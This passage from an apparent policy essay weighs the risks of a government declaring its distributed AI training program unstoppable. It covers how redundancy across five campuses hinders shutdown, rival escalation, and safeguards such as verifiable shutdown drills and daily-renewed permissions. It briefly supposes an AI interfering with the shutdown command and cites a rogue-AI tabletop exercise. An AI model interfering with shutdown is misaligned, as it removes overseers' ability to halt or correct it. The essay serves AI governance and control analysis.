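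The features that protect a program from attackers could also make it harder for the owner to stop. If training continues after observers disconnect one campus, worried engineers would have to stop all five to halt it. If they had a 90 percent chance of stopping each campus in time, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all five would be about 59 percent. Software that automatically restores lost copies of the model could undo their work.

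The owner still has big advantages over an outside attacker, because it knows where every site is and controls the power supply. A single command might stop the whole program, unless the AI had interfered with that command. But staff who had trained for months to keep the program running during an attack might suspect that a shutdown order was an enemy trick.

A government would also face political obstacles to stopping its own AI. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions about a fictional government-backed model that criminals used for cyberattacks. The state had publicly supported the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance. A government that had boasted that nobody could stop its AI would have a similar reason to hesitate. In the second part of the exercise, a competitor with published weights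 offered the same abilities, and governments lost the leverage they'd had over the first developer.

The rival would see an intrusion from a country that had just declared its AI program unstoppable, and might not believe it was an accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which players faced an attack by a rogue AI. The players' judgment about who was responsible shaped their response. Four sessions give only an initial view, and the players again represented only the United States.

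If the rival did believe the owner, it might be even more frightened. It could do little to help stop the program, because the owner had spent months removing the weak points an outsider could use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that tests for dangerous AI lose much of their value if nobody can halt development when a system fails them.

### Safer ways to make the announcement

The government could have waited to make the announcement until it had moved the chips. In the example, nine months of silence turns a strike from a gain of 11 for the rival into a loss of 23. Satellites would still show the construction, so silence isn't complete protection, but the rival would have less reason to assume the worst.

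A growing AI program is never really finished, however. Suppose the five equal campuses are the largest in the world when they open. If the record campus size keeps doubling every ten months and the owner builds a new record campus 23 months later, that campus would be about five times as large as each of the first five. It would hold half of the owner's chips, so the program would be vulnerable again. To keep its claim true, the owner would have to add several campuses of similar size at a time, even if one huge campus were cheaper.

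The owner could also promise to limit how it uses its AI, for example by not tracking the rival's missile submarines with it. The rival couldn't easily check this, and the owner might break the promise later. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. Inspectors could then recognize the military systems they were shown, but they might miss a hidden one.

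A promise might help even if the rival only partly believed it. If the promise lowered the value of a year of delay from 100 to 70, the 150-day delay would be worth 29, just under the cost of a strike.

A shutdown method that the rival can verify would address the fear of losing control. The owner could stop all five campuses on a date chosen by observers, who would watch the heat from the cooling equipment fall. This would show that the owner can stop the known campuses together, but not that there are no others or that the owner would do so in a real emergency.

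It is harder to decide what the chips should do when no order arrives. If they keep running until officials tell them to stop, the program can survive an attack that kills those officials, but a malfunctioning AI could also keep running after such an attack. If the chips stop unless officials renew their permission every day, a malfunction is easier to contain, but an attacker can halt the program by cutting communications. As a compromise, the country could require daily permission only for training new models and let the chips that run existing models continue without it. It would then keep its AI services after an attack, though a rival could still delay the training of new models.

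Warning the rival privately is the easiest of these measures. The rival's officials could ask what the announcement meant before their own public demanded a response, and the owner could invite them to a drill. In Swaine's simulation, a conversation like this might have exposed the misunderstanding early. But a private claim is as easy to fake as a public one, and a warning before the move is finished gives the rival the same nine months to attack. The owner should therefore finish the move before giving the warning, then wait a few weeks before going public. It would also have to decide whom to warn, because if an American government told only Beijing, Moscow would learn about it from the news.
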